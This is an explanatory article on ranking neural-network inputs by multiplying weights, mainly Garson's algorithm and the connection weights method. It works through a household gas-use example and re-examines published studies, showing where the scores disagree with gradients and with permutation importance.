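# Ranking a neural network's inputs by multiplying its weights, and why weights alone are not enough

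## What it means to rank a network's inputs

Weight-product attribution methods estimate which inputs matter most to a trained neural network. A neural network is a function built from simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions fit a set of examples. To score an input, these methods multiply the weights along each path from that input to the output and add up the products. The two best-known versions are Garson's algorithm (1991), which ignores the signs of the weights, and the connection weights method (2004), which keeps them. Both calculate scores from the weights alone, without running the network on any data.

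Scientists who use networks as statistical models still publish such scores. In *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs*, Kiran, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks on diet, sleep and mood data from 15,774 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They multiplied the weights through two layers of units to get the "influence" of one variable on another. White bread's influence on sleeplessness was −1.28 among healthy people and 0.23 among people with type 2 diabetes. Kiran and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the links between food and mood reorganise in the disease, though they don't call the links causal. Whether the scores support even this non-causal reading depends on what they measure.

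### A network with one hidden layer

Take a network that predicts how much gas a house burns in a day, in cubic metres. It has three inputs. Two of them, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are temperatures in degrees Celsius from a pair of outdoor thermometers that hang side by side and always agree. The third, $x_3$, is the number of people at home. Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden units. As Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe the computation, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. In symbols:

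$$z_h = \sum_i w_{ih}\,x_i + b_h, \qquad a_h = \varphi(z_h), \qquad y = \sum_h v_h\,a_h + c.$$

Here $w_{ih}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$, $b_h$ is that unit's bias, $z_h$ is its weighted sum, and $a_h$ is its activation, the value it outputs on this example. The output weight $v_h$ connects hidden unit $h$ to the output $y$, and $c$ is the output's bias.

The activation function $\varphi$ makes the network nonlinear. The most common choice in modern networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\varphi(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, $\varphi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1.

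Let the gas network use ReLU and have these (unrealistically tidy) weights:

| | from $x_1$ | from $x_2$ | from $x_3$ | bias $b_h$ | output weight $v_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

with $c = 0.2$. On a day when both thermometers read 6 °C and three people are at home,

$$z_1 = -0.5\cdot 6 - 0.5\cdot 6 + 16 = 10, \qquad z_2 = 3,$$

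and both sums are positive, so $a_1 = 10$ and $a_2 = 3$. The prediction is $y = 0.5\cdot 10 + 0.4\cdot 3 + 0.2 = 6.4$ cubic metres. Hidden unit 1 has computed how far the day falls short of 16 °C, the temperature below which this household turns the heating on. Hidden unit 2 stands for hot water, and the constant for the cooker.

If both thermometers read 20 °C, the first weighted sum is $-10 - 10 + 16 = -4$, ReLU turns it into zero, and the prediction drops to $0 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$. Both readings could rise another ten degrees without changing the prediction. A sigmoid unit always responds to changes in its weighted sum, but only slightly when the sum is far from zero. Raising the sum from 10 to 11, for example, increases the activation from 0.99995 by less than 0.0001.

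### One score per example, or one for the whole network

How much the first thermometer matters to this network depends on the day. On the cold day, raising $x_1$ alone by one degree lowers the prediction from 6.4 to 6.15, a change of −0.25. On the warm day, the same increase doesn't change the prediction. Each of these effects is a per-example importance. A ranking usually needs global importance, which is one score per input for the whole network or dataset.

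In a linear model the two kinds are compatible. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) illustrates them with the formula $\hat y = \beta_0 + x_1\beta_1 + \dots + x_p\beta_p$. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the global effect of input $i$, and the product $x_i\beta_i$ is its contribution to one prediction. Increasing $x_i$ by one unit always adds $\beta_i$ to the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs.

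The gas network has no such constant. A global score for the thermometer has to combine the −0.25 that holds on some days with the 0 that holds on others, and the obvious way is to average over days. In a town where every day stays below 15 °C, the average is −0.25. If half the days are that cold and the other half are warmer than 16 °C, it's −0.125, and in a place that never needs heating, it's zero. The weights are identical in all three places, but the input distribution (which input values occur, how often, and in which combinations) differs.

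### Three meanings of "importance"

So far "importance" has meant how far the prediction moves, but people also use the word for at least two other things. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) lists all three. They are separate questions, which we can call the causal, accuracy and movement questions. The causal question is whether changing a variable would change the real outcome. The accuracy question is whether removing the variable from the model would make its predictions less accurate. The movement question is whether changing the variable would change the prediction.

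The first thermometer gets different answers. On the movement question it matters, at 0.25 cubic metres per degree on cold days.

On the accuracy question it doesn't matter at all. Remove it, train the network again, and the new network can put a weight of −1 on the remaining thermometer and make exactly the same predictions. The same goes for the second thermometer, so each is dispensable although the pair is not. (Removing an input without retraining is a different operation. If $x_1$ becomes 0 in the finished network on the 6 °C day, the prediction jumps to 7.9. But then the network is working on a pair of readings that two thermometers on the same wall would never produce, and Mase and colleagues argue that nobody should trust explanations built on such impossible inputs.)

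The thermometer doesn't matter causally either, for a different reason. Warming it by hand changes $x_1$ but not the amount of gas burned, because gas use depends on the cold itself, which the thermometer only measures.

An input can also have a real effect even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a second network receives the thermostat setting and the number of hours the burner ran. The burner hours determine the amount of gas burned, so training can leave the thermostat with a weight of zero without losing accuracy. Turning the thermostat up still burns more gas, because it keeps the burner on for longer.

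| Input | Does the prediction move with it? | Does accuracy fall without it, after retraining? | Would changing it change the gas burnt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical thermometers | yes, on cold days | no | no |
| A thermometer with no duplicate | yes, on cold days | yes | no |
| People at home | yes | yes | yes |
| Thermostat, with burner hours also an input | no | no | yes |

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, work out the general theory behind cases like these. They define what it is for a variable to have no importance under each meaning of the word, and then ask when the definitions agree. They connect some of the definitions through a further, statistical question, which is whether the variable carries any information about the target that the other variables lack. This question has the same answer as the movement question, taken strictly as whether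 the function depends on the variable at all, if the inputs determine the target exactly, no input is redundant, and some regularity conditions hold. The identical thermometers fail the redundancy condition. The statistical question has the same answer as the accuracy question if the class of models is rich enough and the error measure is suitable. Raskutti and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise with a target equal to $x_1^2$ and a second input $x_2 = x_1^2$. A linear model loses accuracy without $x_2$, although $x_1$ alone determines the target, so a variable's importance for accuracy is always relative to a kind of model.

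The causal question is the hardest to answer from a trained network. Raskutti and colleagues link it to statistical association only when the variable's values are assigned by chance, as in a randomised trial. That link doesn't apply in a cohort study like the UK Biobank, where people choose their own breakfasts.

These results only distinguish zero from non-zero, but a ranking has to compare sizes. In the gas network, one more person adds 0.4 cubic metres and one more degree on a thermometer removes 0.25, so people rank first per unit. But over a winter in which the temperature ranges from −4 to 16 °C, a single thermometer can change the prediction by 5 cubic metres, while a household that varies between zero and four people can change it by only 1.6. Measuring the temperature in Fahrenheit would shrink the per-degree effect to 0.14 without changing the predictions. For this reason, Pizarroso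 and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs before comparing gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes in each input.

What "importance" means depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts credit scoring with biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model responds to, even if the model is wrong about the world, while a biologist uses the model only to learn about cells. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2019) ranks inputs by their contribution to accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) does too, but separates what an input contributes to a given model from what it could contribute to the best possible model. Probably no score would satisfy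 everyone. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) sets out axioms for scores across these settings (one prediction or the whole dataset, the model or the data) and finds that some essential properties cannot all hold at once.

Mase and colleagues conclude from this variety that attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance, so testing which method best recovers the "true" scores can't settle which definition is best. I think this is a reason to choose a definition before running such a test, because the test makes sense once the definition is fixed.

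For any given set of days, we can measure exactly how much each input moves the gas network's prediction by changing its readings and recomputing. We can then check whether a score ranks the inputs in the same order.

### Why read the scores off the weights

A score made from weights alone avoids most of this work. The global version of the connection weights method in Koenen and Wright's software needs a trained network but no data, so it can be used when a hospital can release a model but not the patient records behind it. The arithmetic is also simple. Kiran and colleagues' networks have hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which makes 2,048 paths from any input to an output, and two matrix multiplications cover them all. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-based scores take longer to compute, and that the time grows with both the network and the dataset. *Modeling the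 relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* uses Garson's algorithm and gives the lack of additional training as the algorithm's key advantage. Methods that use only weights also produce one number per input, so the inputs can be sorted directly.

Sometimes the order looks right. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies Garson's algorithm to a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals from two electrical currents, one associated with each chemical. The algorithm ranked each chemical's own current first, as expected, but with only two inputs, a random order would be right half the time.

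These scores are open to doubt because, as Koenen and Wright point out, the connection weights method ignores every bias and activation function. In the gas network, the bias of 16 sets the threshold for heating weather, and ReLU applies it. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) raises the same problem for deeper networks, where a unit's outgoing weights stop reflecting its importance once the unit is inactive.

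Ranking hidden units by weight has the same problem as ranking inputs by weight. Hidden unit 1 has a larger output weight (0.5) than hidden unit 2 (0.4), so it ranks higher. That order is correct on the cold day, when unit 1 adds 5 cubic metres to the prediction and unit 2 adds 1.2, but wrong on the warm day, when unit 1 adds 0 and unit 2 still adds 1.2.

Whether a score computed from weights alone ranks inputs or hidden units correctly depends on which meaning of importance is used and on the distribution of inputs the network receives, and the weights contain neither.

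## How weights are multiplied into importance scores

All the scores in this family start from the same number. For input $i$ and hidden unit $h$, multiply the weight going into the unit by the weight coming out of it:

$$p_{ih} = w_{ih}\,v_h.$$

In the gas network, the weights on the path from each thermometer through hidden unit 1 multiply to −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and those on the path from the number of people at home through hidden unit 2 multiply to 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Every other path has a zero weight, so its product is 0. Most networks have many non-zero paths from each input to the output, and the methods differ in how they combine the products.

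Tchaban, Taylor and Griffin (1998), in *Establishing impacts of the inputs in a feedforward neural network*, developed a way to measure each input's impact on a network that forecast a British retailer's turnover. Wang, Jones and Partridge (2000), in *Assessing the Impact of Input Features in a Feedforward Neural Network*, later named it the "weight product" technique and tested it against a method of their own.

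### Garson's algorithm

Garson's algorithm dates from a 1991 article, *Interpreting neural network connection weights*, and Goh modified it in 1995. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out its steps:

1. For every path, multiply the two weights and drop the sign, which gives $|w_{ih}v_h|$.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the total for all inputs, so that the inputs' shares of that unit add up to 1.
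3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores add up to 100%.

In the gas network, the two thermometers each get half of hidden unit 1's share, and the number of people gets all of hidden unit 2's share. The importance scores are 25% for each thermometer and 50% for the number of people.

Step 2 has a side effect that is easy to miss. The output weight $v_h$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

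$$\frac{|w_{ih}v_h|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}v_h|} = \frac{|v_h|\,|w_{ih}|}{|v_h|\sum_k |w_{kh}|} = \frac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}.$$

Multiplying by the output weight in step 1 therefore does not change the importance scores, and a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. Suppose the output weight of hidden unit 2 were 0.0004 instead of 0.4. Each extra person would then add less than half a litre of gas to the daily prediction, but the algorithm would still give the number of people 50% of the importance.

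Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, point out this cancellation and use a second form of the algorithm that avoids it. The second form multiplies each share by the size of the output weight after step 2:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_h \frac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}\,|v_h|}{\sum_h |v_h|}.$$

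We call the two versions the cancelling form and the output-weighted form. With the original weights, the output-weighted form assigns 27.8% of the importance to each of the two thermometers and 44.4% to the number of people. With the tiny output weight, the share for the number of people drops to less than 0.1%.

The choice between the forms can reverse a scientific conclusion. Ding and colleagues trained a network to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a textile dye from water, using the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of the dye, and the concentration of the colourless product that the dye turns into. One of the network's six hidden units has an output weight of 12.8, and none of the other five exceeds 0.7 in size. That unit carries 90% of the total output weight, but the cancelling form gives each hidden unit an equal one-sixth share. The cancelling form ranks the enzyme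 ratio last at 20.9%, behind the dye at 52.3% and the product at 26.7%. The output-weighted form ranks it first at 55.0%, ahead of the dye at 37.8% and the product at 7.2%. Ding and colleagues report the 55% as their main finding about the system.

Published accounts disagree about which form was Garson's. Ding and colleagues present the cancelling form as the original and the output-weighted form as a correction. Kingston and colleagues also give the cancelling form under Garson's name. But chemists writing in 2025 attribute the output-weighted formula to Garson's 1991 article. A reader who finds "Garson's algorithm" in a methods section therefore can't tell from the name which form the researchers used.

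The output-weighted form also has a weakness that the cancelling form lacks. In a ReLU network, dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its output weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Do this to hidden unit 2 of the gas network, and the weight from the number of people becomes 0.1 while the output weight becomes 4. One more person still adds 0.4 cubic metres. But the output-weighted scores change from 27.8%, 27.8% and 44.4% to 5.6%, 5.6% and 88.9%. Two networks that agree on every possible day can therefore get very different scores. (Sigmoid units don't allow this exchange, so the older networks for which Garson designed the algorithm escape the problem.)

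### The connection weights method

Olden and Jackson (2002) took a simpler route. They kept the signs, skipped the shares, and added up the products:

$$C_i = \sum_h w_{ih}\,v_h.$$

In 2004, Olden, Joy and Death compared this score with others on simulated data and found that it ranked the inputs more accurately than Garson's algorithm did. The method has since been called the connection weights method, or Olden's method. The gas network's scores are −0.25, −0.25 and 0.4. The rescaling above doesn't change them, because dividing one weight by ten and multiplying the other by ten leaves their product unchanged.

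A product is positive when the two weights on the path have the same sign and negative when the signs differ. Kingston and colleagues give the main argument for keeping the signs. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly offset each other. Garson's algorithm instead adds their absolute values, which makes the input look more important than it should.

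This argument assumes that both units respond on the same examples. Suppose the house also had a gas-fired air conditioner, and the network had a third hidden unit that became active above 25 °C. Each thermometer could then have a product of −0.25 through the heating unit and +0.25 through the cooling unit. Its score would be zero, even though the prediction would change with temperature on both cold and hot days.

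Unlike Garson's percentages, the raw sums have no fixed scale. According to R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, users should compare the sums only between inputs of the same network.

The sign of a score is supposed to give the direction of an input's effect, but it can be wrong, as it was for the dye in Ding and colleagues' network. The connection weights scores are 28.01 for the enzyme ratio, 10.16 for the dye and −3.64 for the product. The dye's positive score suggests that more dye speeds up the reaction. But when Ding and colleagues varied the inputs of the same network one at a time, the predicted rate fell as the dye concentration rose. Their laboratory results and a linear regression on the same data also indicate that more dye slows the reaction.

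The published weights suggest an explanation. The hidden unit with the large output weight contributes +17.2 to the dye's score, and the other five together contribute −7.1. That unit has a bias of 5.0, so with the inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, its weighted sum always lies between 1.2 and 8.8. If the unit has an S-shaped activation function, as was usual for such networks, its output is close to its maximum over most of that range and barely changes with the dye. The score still counts the dye's full contribution through this unit, because the formula leaves out the bias. The same unit accounts for most of the output-weighted Garson score, so the agreement between the two methods on this network (both rank the enzyme ratio first, the dye second and the product third) is weaker support for the ranking than it seems.

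In addition to the size of the sum, Olden and Jackson used a randomisation test to judge whether an input's score is larger than chance would produce. They trained a network on the real data and recorded each input's score. Then they shuffled the target values, which destroys any relation between inputs and target, trained a new network, and recorded its scores. They repeated this many times. An input counted as significant if its score on the real data exceeded 95% of its scores on the shuffled data.

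Kingston and colleagues tried a variation of this test on an artificial time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. They gave the network the previous 15 values as inputs. After one round, all 15 inputs remained, and the largest scores, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which were not used to generate the series. The strongest of the three correct inputs scored −1.34. After four rounds of testing, removing the insignificant inputs and retraining, only the three correct inputs remained. The two networks predicted noisy data almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.542 and 0.544, so the error in the first set of scores could not be detected from accuracy. The test needs the training data and many extra training runs, so it loses the main advantage of reading scores off the weights.

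### One network scored three ways

A published example makes it possible to compare the formulas number by number. Ibrahim (2013) printed the weights of a trained network with three inputs and four hidden units, and csiu (2017), in *Day32*, a blog post, reproduced them along with several of the calculations:

| Hidden unit | from $x_1$ | from $x_2$ | from $x_3$ | output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
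| 1 | −0.8604 | −6.6167 | −1.7338 | −5.2075 |
| 2 | 1.0651 | 1.5142 | 1.4107 | 2.0158 |
| 3 | −0.1392 | −5.3051 | −1.4207 | −4.4617 |
| 4 | 1.0666 | 1.3358 | 0.7845 | 1.5858 |

In every row, the incoming weights have the same sign as the output weight, so all twelve products are positive. For $x_1$ they are 4.48, 2.15, 0.62 and 1.69, which add up to 8.94. The sums for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 63.30 and 19.46. Dividing by the total turns them into percentages that we can set beside Garson's:

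| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, cancelling form | 17.9% | 57.2% | 24.9% |
| Garson, output-weighted form | 12.4% | 64.9% | 22.7% |
| Connection weights | 9.8% | 69.0% | 21.2% |

People usually explain the difference between Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method by the treatment of signs. Here signs can't be the reason, because there are no negative products. The difference comes from how much each hidden unit counts. When all the products have the same sign, each of the three scores is a weighted average of the same within-unit shares:

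$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h u_h\,\frac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}, \qquad \sum_h u_h = 1.$$

In the cancelling form, $u_h$ is the same for every unit. In the output-weighted form, it is proportional to $|v_h|$. In the connection weights method, it is proportional to $|v_h|\sum_k|w_{kh}|$, so a unit counts for more when its incoming or outgoing weights are larger in magnitude.

| Hidden unit | Share of $x_1$ in this unit | $u_h$, cancelling | $u_h$, output-weighted | $u_h$, connection weights |
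|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 25% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 25% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 25% | 33.6% | 33.4% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 25% | 11.9% | 5.5% |

Input $x_1$ has its largest shares in hidden units 2 and 4, whose incoming and outgoing weights are small. The cancelling form gives these two units half the total influence, but the connection weights method gives them only about a seventh, so the score of $x_1$ nearly halves from the first method to the last.

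Ibrahim also proposed two scores. One multiplies the connection weights sum by a partial correlation (the correlation between an input and the target after allowing for the other inputs) and gives $x_2$ a score of 76.3%. The other, called "most squares", ignores the output weights and adds up the squared changes in each input's weights from the start to the end of training. It gives $x_2$ a score of 89.9%. csiu objects that this score depends on the random initial weights.

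All five scores rank $x_2$ first, $x_3$ second and $x_1$ third. But the percentage for $x_2$ ranges from 57% to 90%, so a statement such as "this variable accounts for 57% of the importance" depends as much on the formula as on the network.

### Deeper networks and single examples

The signed sum extends easily to networks with more than one hidden layer. A path now passes through one unit in each layer, and its product has one factor for every connection along it. There is no need to list the paths one by one. As Koenen and Wright describe the calculation, you start at the output with a score of 1 and work backwards. The score of a unit is the sum, over the units it feeds in the next layer, of the connecting weight times that unit's score:

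$$R_i^{\,l} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,R_j^{\,l+1}.$$

In matrix form, let $W_1$ hold the weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit, and let $W_2, \dots, W_L$ hold the weights of the later layers in the same way. The scores of all inputs are then

$$C = W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L,$$

with one row per input and one column per output. For the gas network this is

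$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & 0\\ -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.25\\ -0.25\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we deleted every activation function, the network would become a linear model with exactly these coefficients.

Some networks also have skip connections, which run from an input to the output without passing through a hidden unit. The R function for Olden's method adds their weights to the sum. R Documentation advises caution with the result, because the original method didn't cover skip connections.

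Koenen and Wright's software also offers a per-example version. It multiplies each global score by the value of the input:

$$C_i(x) = x_i\,C_i.$$

On the day when both thermometers read 6 °C and three people are at home, the scores are −1.5, −1.5 and 1.2, which add up to −1.8. The biases, carried through to the output in the same way, add 0.5 × 16 + 0.2 = 8.2. The total, −1.8 + 8.2 = 6.4, equals the network's prediction. Leaving ReLU out of the calculation doesn't change the result here because both hidden units are active.

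On the 20 °C day with the same three people, the scores are −10 for the thermometers together and 1.2 for the people. With the biases, they add up to −0.6 cubic metres of gas, which is impossible, while the network predicts 1.4. The thermometers get their largest scores on a day when small changes in their readings have no effect. Multiplying by the input makes the scores differ from one example to the next, but it doesn't account for which hidden units are active.

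### What researchers compute today

In R, a programming language for statistics, one line of code can calculate these scores. The NeuralNetTools package provides the functions `garson` and `olden`, which both accept networks from several popular R packages. According to the package overview on CRAN, the public archive of R software, `garson` returns values between 0 and 1 that don't show the direction of an input's effect, and it works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The `olden` function returns signed sums and allows several hidden layers and outputs.

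Many researchers write their own code instead, and the formulas they print often differ from the originals. Adhab, Mahdi and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the speed of sound in these solvents. They print the output-weighted form of Garson's algorithm with $v_h$ in place of $|v_h|$. As printed, the formula makes hidden units with negative output weights subtract from the importance of every input that feeds them.

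Adhab and colleagues seem to have left the absolute value out of the printed formula but used it in their calculation. They also publish the network's weights, so we can run both versions. Four of the output weights are negative, so the results differ. The printed formula gives the four inputs scores between 16% and 31%. With the absolute value, the scores run from 21% to 29%, which is the range they report. Both versions rank the inputs in the same order.

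Adhab and colleagues' conclusion that all four inputs strongly influence the speed of sound is more doubtful. Garson's scores always add up to 100%, so four equally useless inputs would get 25% each. Averaging over many hidden units also makes the scores more similar. If the weights into 16 hidden units were random, each input's score would typically fall within a few percentage points of 25%, which is about where these scores fall.

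Ibrahim, Albadr and colleagues (2025; a different Ibrahim from the one above), in *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, print the same formula without the absolute value and draw the same conclusion from scores of 14% to 19%. Their network has six inputs, so an equal split would give each 16.7%. They give a single range of scores for the network's three outputs, but the printed formula would produce a separate set for each output, since each has its own output weights.

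Older papers also misplace absolute values. Ding and colleagues print the connection weights formula with absolute values around both weights, although the method is meant to leave them out. They must have calculated the score correctly, because a sum of absolute values cannot produce their result of −3.64. Kingston and colleagues explain that Garson's algorithm uses absolute values but omit them from the equations.

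The code in csiu's post also leaves them out. This is harmless for Ibrahim's network, where every product of weights is positive, but in one hidden unit of Ding and colleagues' network it would give the dye a share of −59% and the product a share of 169%.

Other published importances are harder to reproduce from the weights. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, the study of two chemicals and two electrical currents, lists the weights of both its networks. For 4-nitrophenol, the reported importances of 36% and 64% match the cancelling form. For 2-nitrophenol, the study reports 59% for the chemical's own current and 41% for the other. The listed weights give 50% and 50% in the cancelling form and 44% and 56% in the output-weighted form, so neither version puts the chemical's own current first. Leaving out the last of the four hidden units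 in the table gives 59% and 41% in the output-weighted form, though that may be a coincidence. The study also describes the best network for this chemical as having two hidden units, so the table may show a different network's weights. Signed products would have ranked each chemical's own current first in both networks.

The formula in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, a social science survey in Wuhan, departs further from the original. It has no output weight, and it sums the weights from all the inputs to one hidden unit, so it would give a score for each hidden unit instead of each input. The reported results do look like Garson scores, though, since each of the 54 survey questions has a score and the scores add up to 100%.

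The study then groups the questions into eight themes. A theme's score is the sum of its questions' scores. For example, the scores for the seven questions on ecological habitability add up to exactly the 11.657% reported for that theme. A theme can therefore rank higher because the survey has more questions about it. The study also says the top two themes explain 43% of the model's variance. But Garson's algorithm divides up the weights and doesn't use the data, so its percentages can't measure how much of the variation in happiness a theme explains.

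The diabetes study by Kiran and colleagues describes its influence scores as rooted in Garson's algorithm. Its formula, however, is Olden's, extended to two hidden layers:

$$C_i = \sum_{h_1}\sum_{h_2} w_{i,h_1}\,w_{h_1,h_2}\,w_{h_2,o}.$$

This method keeps the signs of the weights and does not convert the scores into shares of a total. Kiran and colleagues trained 50 networks for each target variable (ten runs, each with five different splits of the data) and reported the median score. This is a sensible precaution because networks that start from different random weights can produce different scores for the same input.

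The problem of comparing networks remains, though. A score that depends only on weights can differ between two groups of people only if each group has its own networks. Comparing white bread's influence in healthy people and people with diabetes therefore means comparing separately trained networks, which the R documentation tells users to avoid.

Some researchers now calculate a second kind of score as a check. *Aerosolized Quercetin-Loaded Chia Seed Polysaccharide Nanoparticles* (2026) uses networks to predict the properties of drug-carrying particles from the concentrations of two polymers, the acidity and the stirring speed. It applies both Garson's algorithm and permutation importance, a removal test that shuffles one input at a time across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions become. For particle size, shuffling gives one polymer 53.3% of the importance, while Garson's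 algorithm gives it 28.6% and spreads the rest almost evenly among the other inputs. For the share of the drug that ends up inside the particles, shuffling ranks the same polymer first, with 49.1%, while Garson's algorithm ranks it third, behind the other polymer and the stirring speed.

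## What a product of weights measures

Garson's algorithm and shuffling gave conflicting results for the networks for drug-carrying particles, and the scores alone don't show which to believe. To decide, we need to know what a product of weights measures. The gradient is the natural comparison because it directly measures how far a prediction moves when an input changes slightly.

### From the gradient to the weight product

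Take a network with one hidden layer and raise input $x_i$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The weighted sum of hidden unit $h$ changes by $w_{ih}\,\varepsilon$. The unit's activation changes by $\varphi'(z_h)$ times as much, where $\varphi'(z_h)$ is the slope of the activation function at the current weighted sum. The output weight then multiplies the change by $v_h$. Adding up the hidden units and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

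$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_h v_h\,\varphi'(z_h)\,w_{ih}.$$

The connection weights score is $C_i = \sum_h v_h\,w_{ih}$, which is the same expression with every $\varphi'(z_h)$ set to 1. The biases affect the gradient only through the weighted sums $z_h$, so setting the slopes to 1 removes the biases too.

For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so each path counts either in full or not at all. In the gas network, both units are on at 6 °C, and the gradient is −0.25, −0.25 and 0.4, the same as the connection weights scores. At 20 °C, the heating unit is off, and the gradient is 0, 0 and 0.4.

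The slope of a sigmoid peaks at 1/4, where the weighted sum is zero, and falls off on both sides. If every unit had a slope of 1/4, all the gradients would shrink by the same factor and keep their order, but units with different slopes can distort the ranking. In the dye network of Ding and colleagues, for example, the slope of the dominant hidden unit ranges from 0.18 down to 0.00015 if it is a sigmoid unit.

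So the method should work best on sigmoid networks whose weighted sums all stay close to zero. But such a network is almost linear, and a linear regression would probably have worked about as well.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the signed sum has a second exact meaning. Hold the other inputs fixed and raise $x_i$ without limit. Eventually every unit with a positive $w_{ih}$ is on and every unit with a negative $w_{ih}$ is off. If we lower $x_i$ without limit, the opposite happens. Each path therefore counts at exactly one of the two extremes, and

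$$C_i = \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_i\to+\infty} + \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_i\to-\infty}.$$

An input's score depends on the function's behaviour at extreme values of that input, which may lie far outside the data. A thermometer's score of −0.25 is the sum of its slope in extreme cold, −0.25, and its slope in extreme heat, zero. In the house with gas-fired air conditioning, the two slopes are −0.25 and 0.25, so the thermometer's score there is zero. The score of 0.4 for the number of people is the slope for enormous households plus the slope for households with a negative number of people.

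### Averaging over the data

To get one number per input, we can average the gradient over the input distribution. Write $E[\cdot]$ for that average. The weights are the same on every example, so they come outside it:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right] = \sum_h v_h\,E[\varphi'(z_h)]\,w_{ih}.$$

To turn weight products into the exact average gradient, we need only the average slope of each hidden unit. For a ReLU unit, the average slope is the share of examples on which the unit is on. With the heating on for half the days, the average gradient for each thermometer is 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, as before. The formula holds for any input distribution, even if the inputs are correlated.

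Computing the average slopes takes only one run of the network over the data. A hospital could publish these averages with the weights, without releasing any patient records, and anyone could then compute the average gradients.

The signed sum of weight products leaves out the hidden units' slopes, so it ranks inputs by their average gradients only in special cases, such as when all the hidden units have the same average slope.

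The average gradient can understate an input's effect, because positive and negative slopes offset each other. Suppose the heating is on for half the days and the gas-fired air conditioning for a tenth. A thermometer's average gradient is then −0.125 + 0.025 = −0.1, while the average size of its gradient, ignoring sign, is 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15. We can add the two sizes only because heating and cooling never run on the same day. If they did, their slopes would offset each other on those days before we took the size. The average size therefore can't be calculated from one statistic per unit, even in a network with one hidden layer.

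### More than one hidden layer

Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, set the gradient beside the signed sum for networks of any depth. With the weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ arranged as before, the two expressions are

$$C = W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L, \qquad \nabla y = W_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 \cdots D_{L-1} W_L,$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the units in hidden layer $l$. Xing and colleagues call the gradient a "weighted version" of the sum. The description is accurate, but the slopes that do the weighting change from one example to the next.

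With two hidden layers, let $h$ run over the units of the first and $k$ over the units of the second. The average gradient is

$$E\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right] = \sum_{h,k} w_{ih}\,w_{hk}\,v_k\;E[\varphi'(z_h)\,\varphi'(z_k)].$$

The repair that worked for one layer would replace the last factor with $E[\varphi'(z_h)]\,E[\varphi'(z_k)]$. But the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated:

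$$E[\varphi'(z_h)\,\varphi'(z_k)] = E[\varphi'(z_h)]\,E[\varphi'(z_k)] + \mathrm{Cov}[\varphi'(z_h), \varphi'(z_k)].$$

Units in the second layer take the first layer's activations as inputs, so their slopes are usually correlated with the slopes of the first-layer units.

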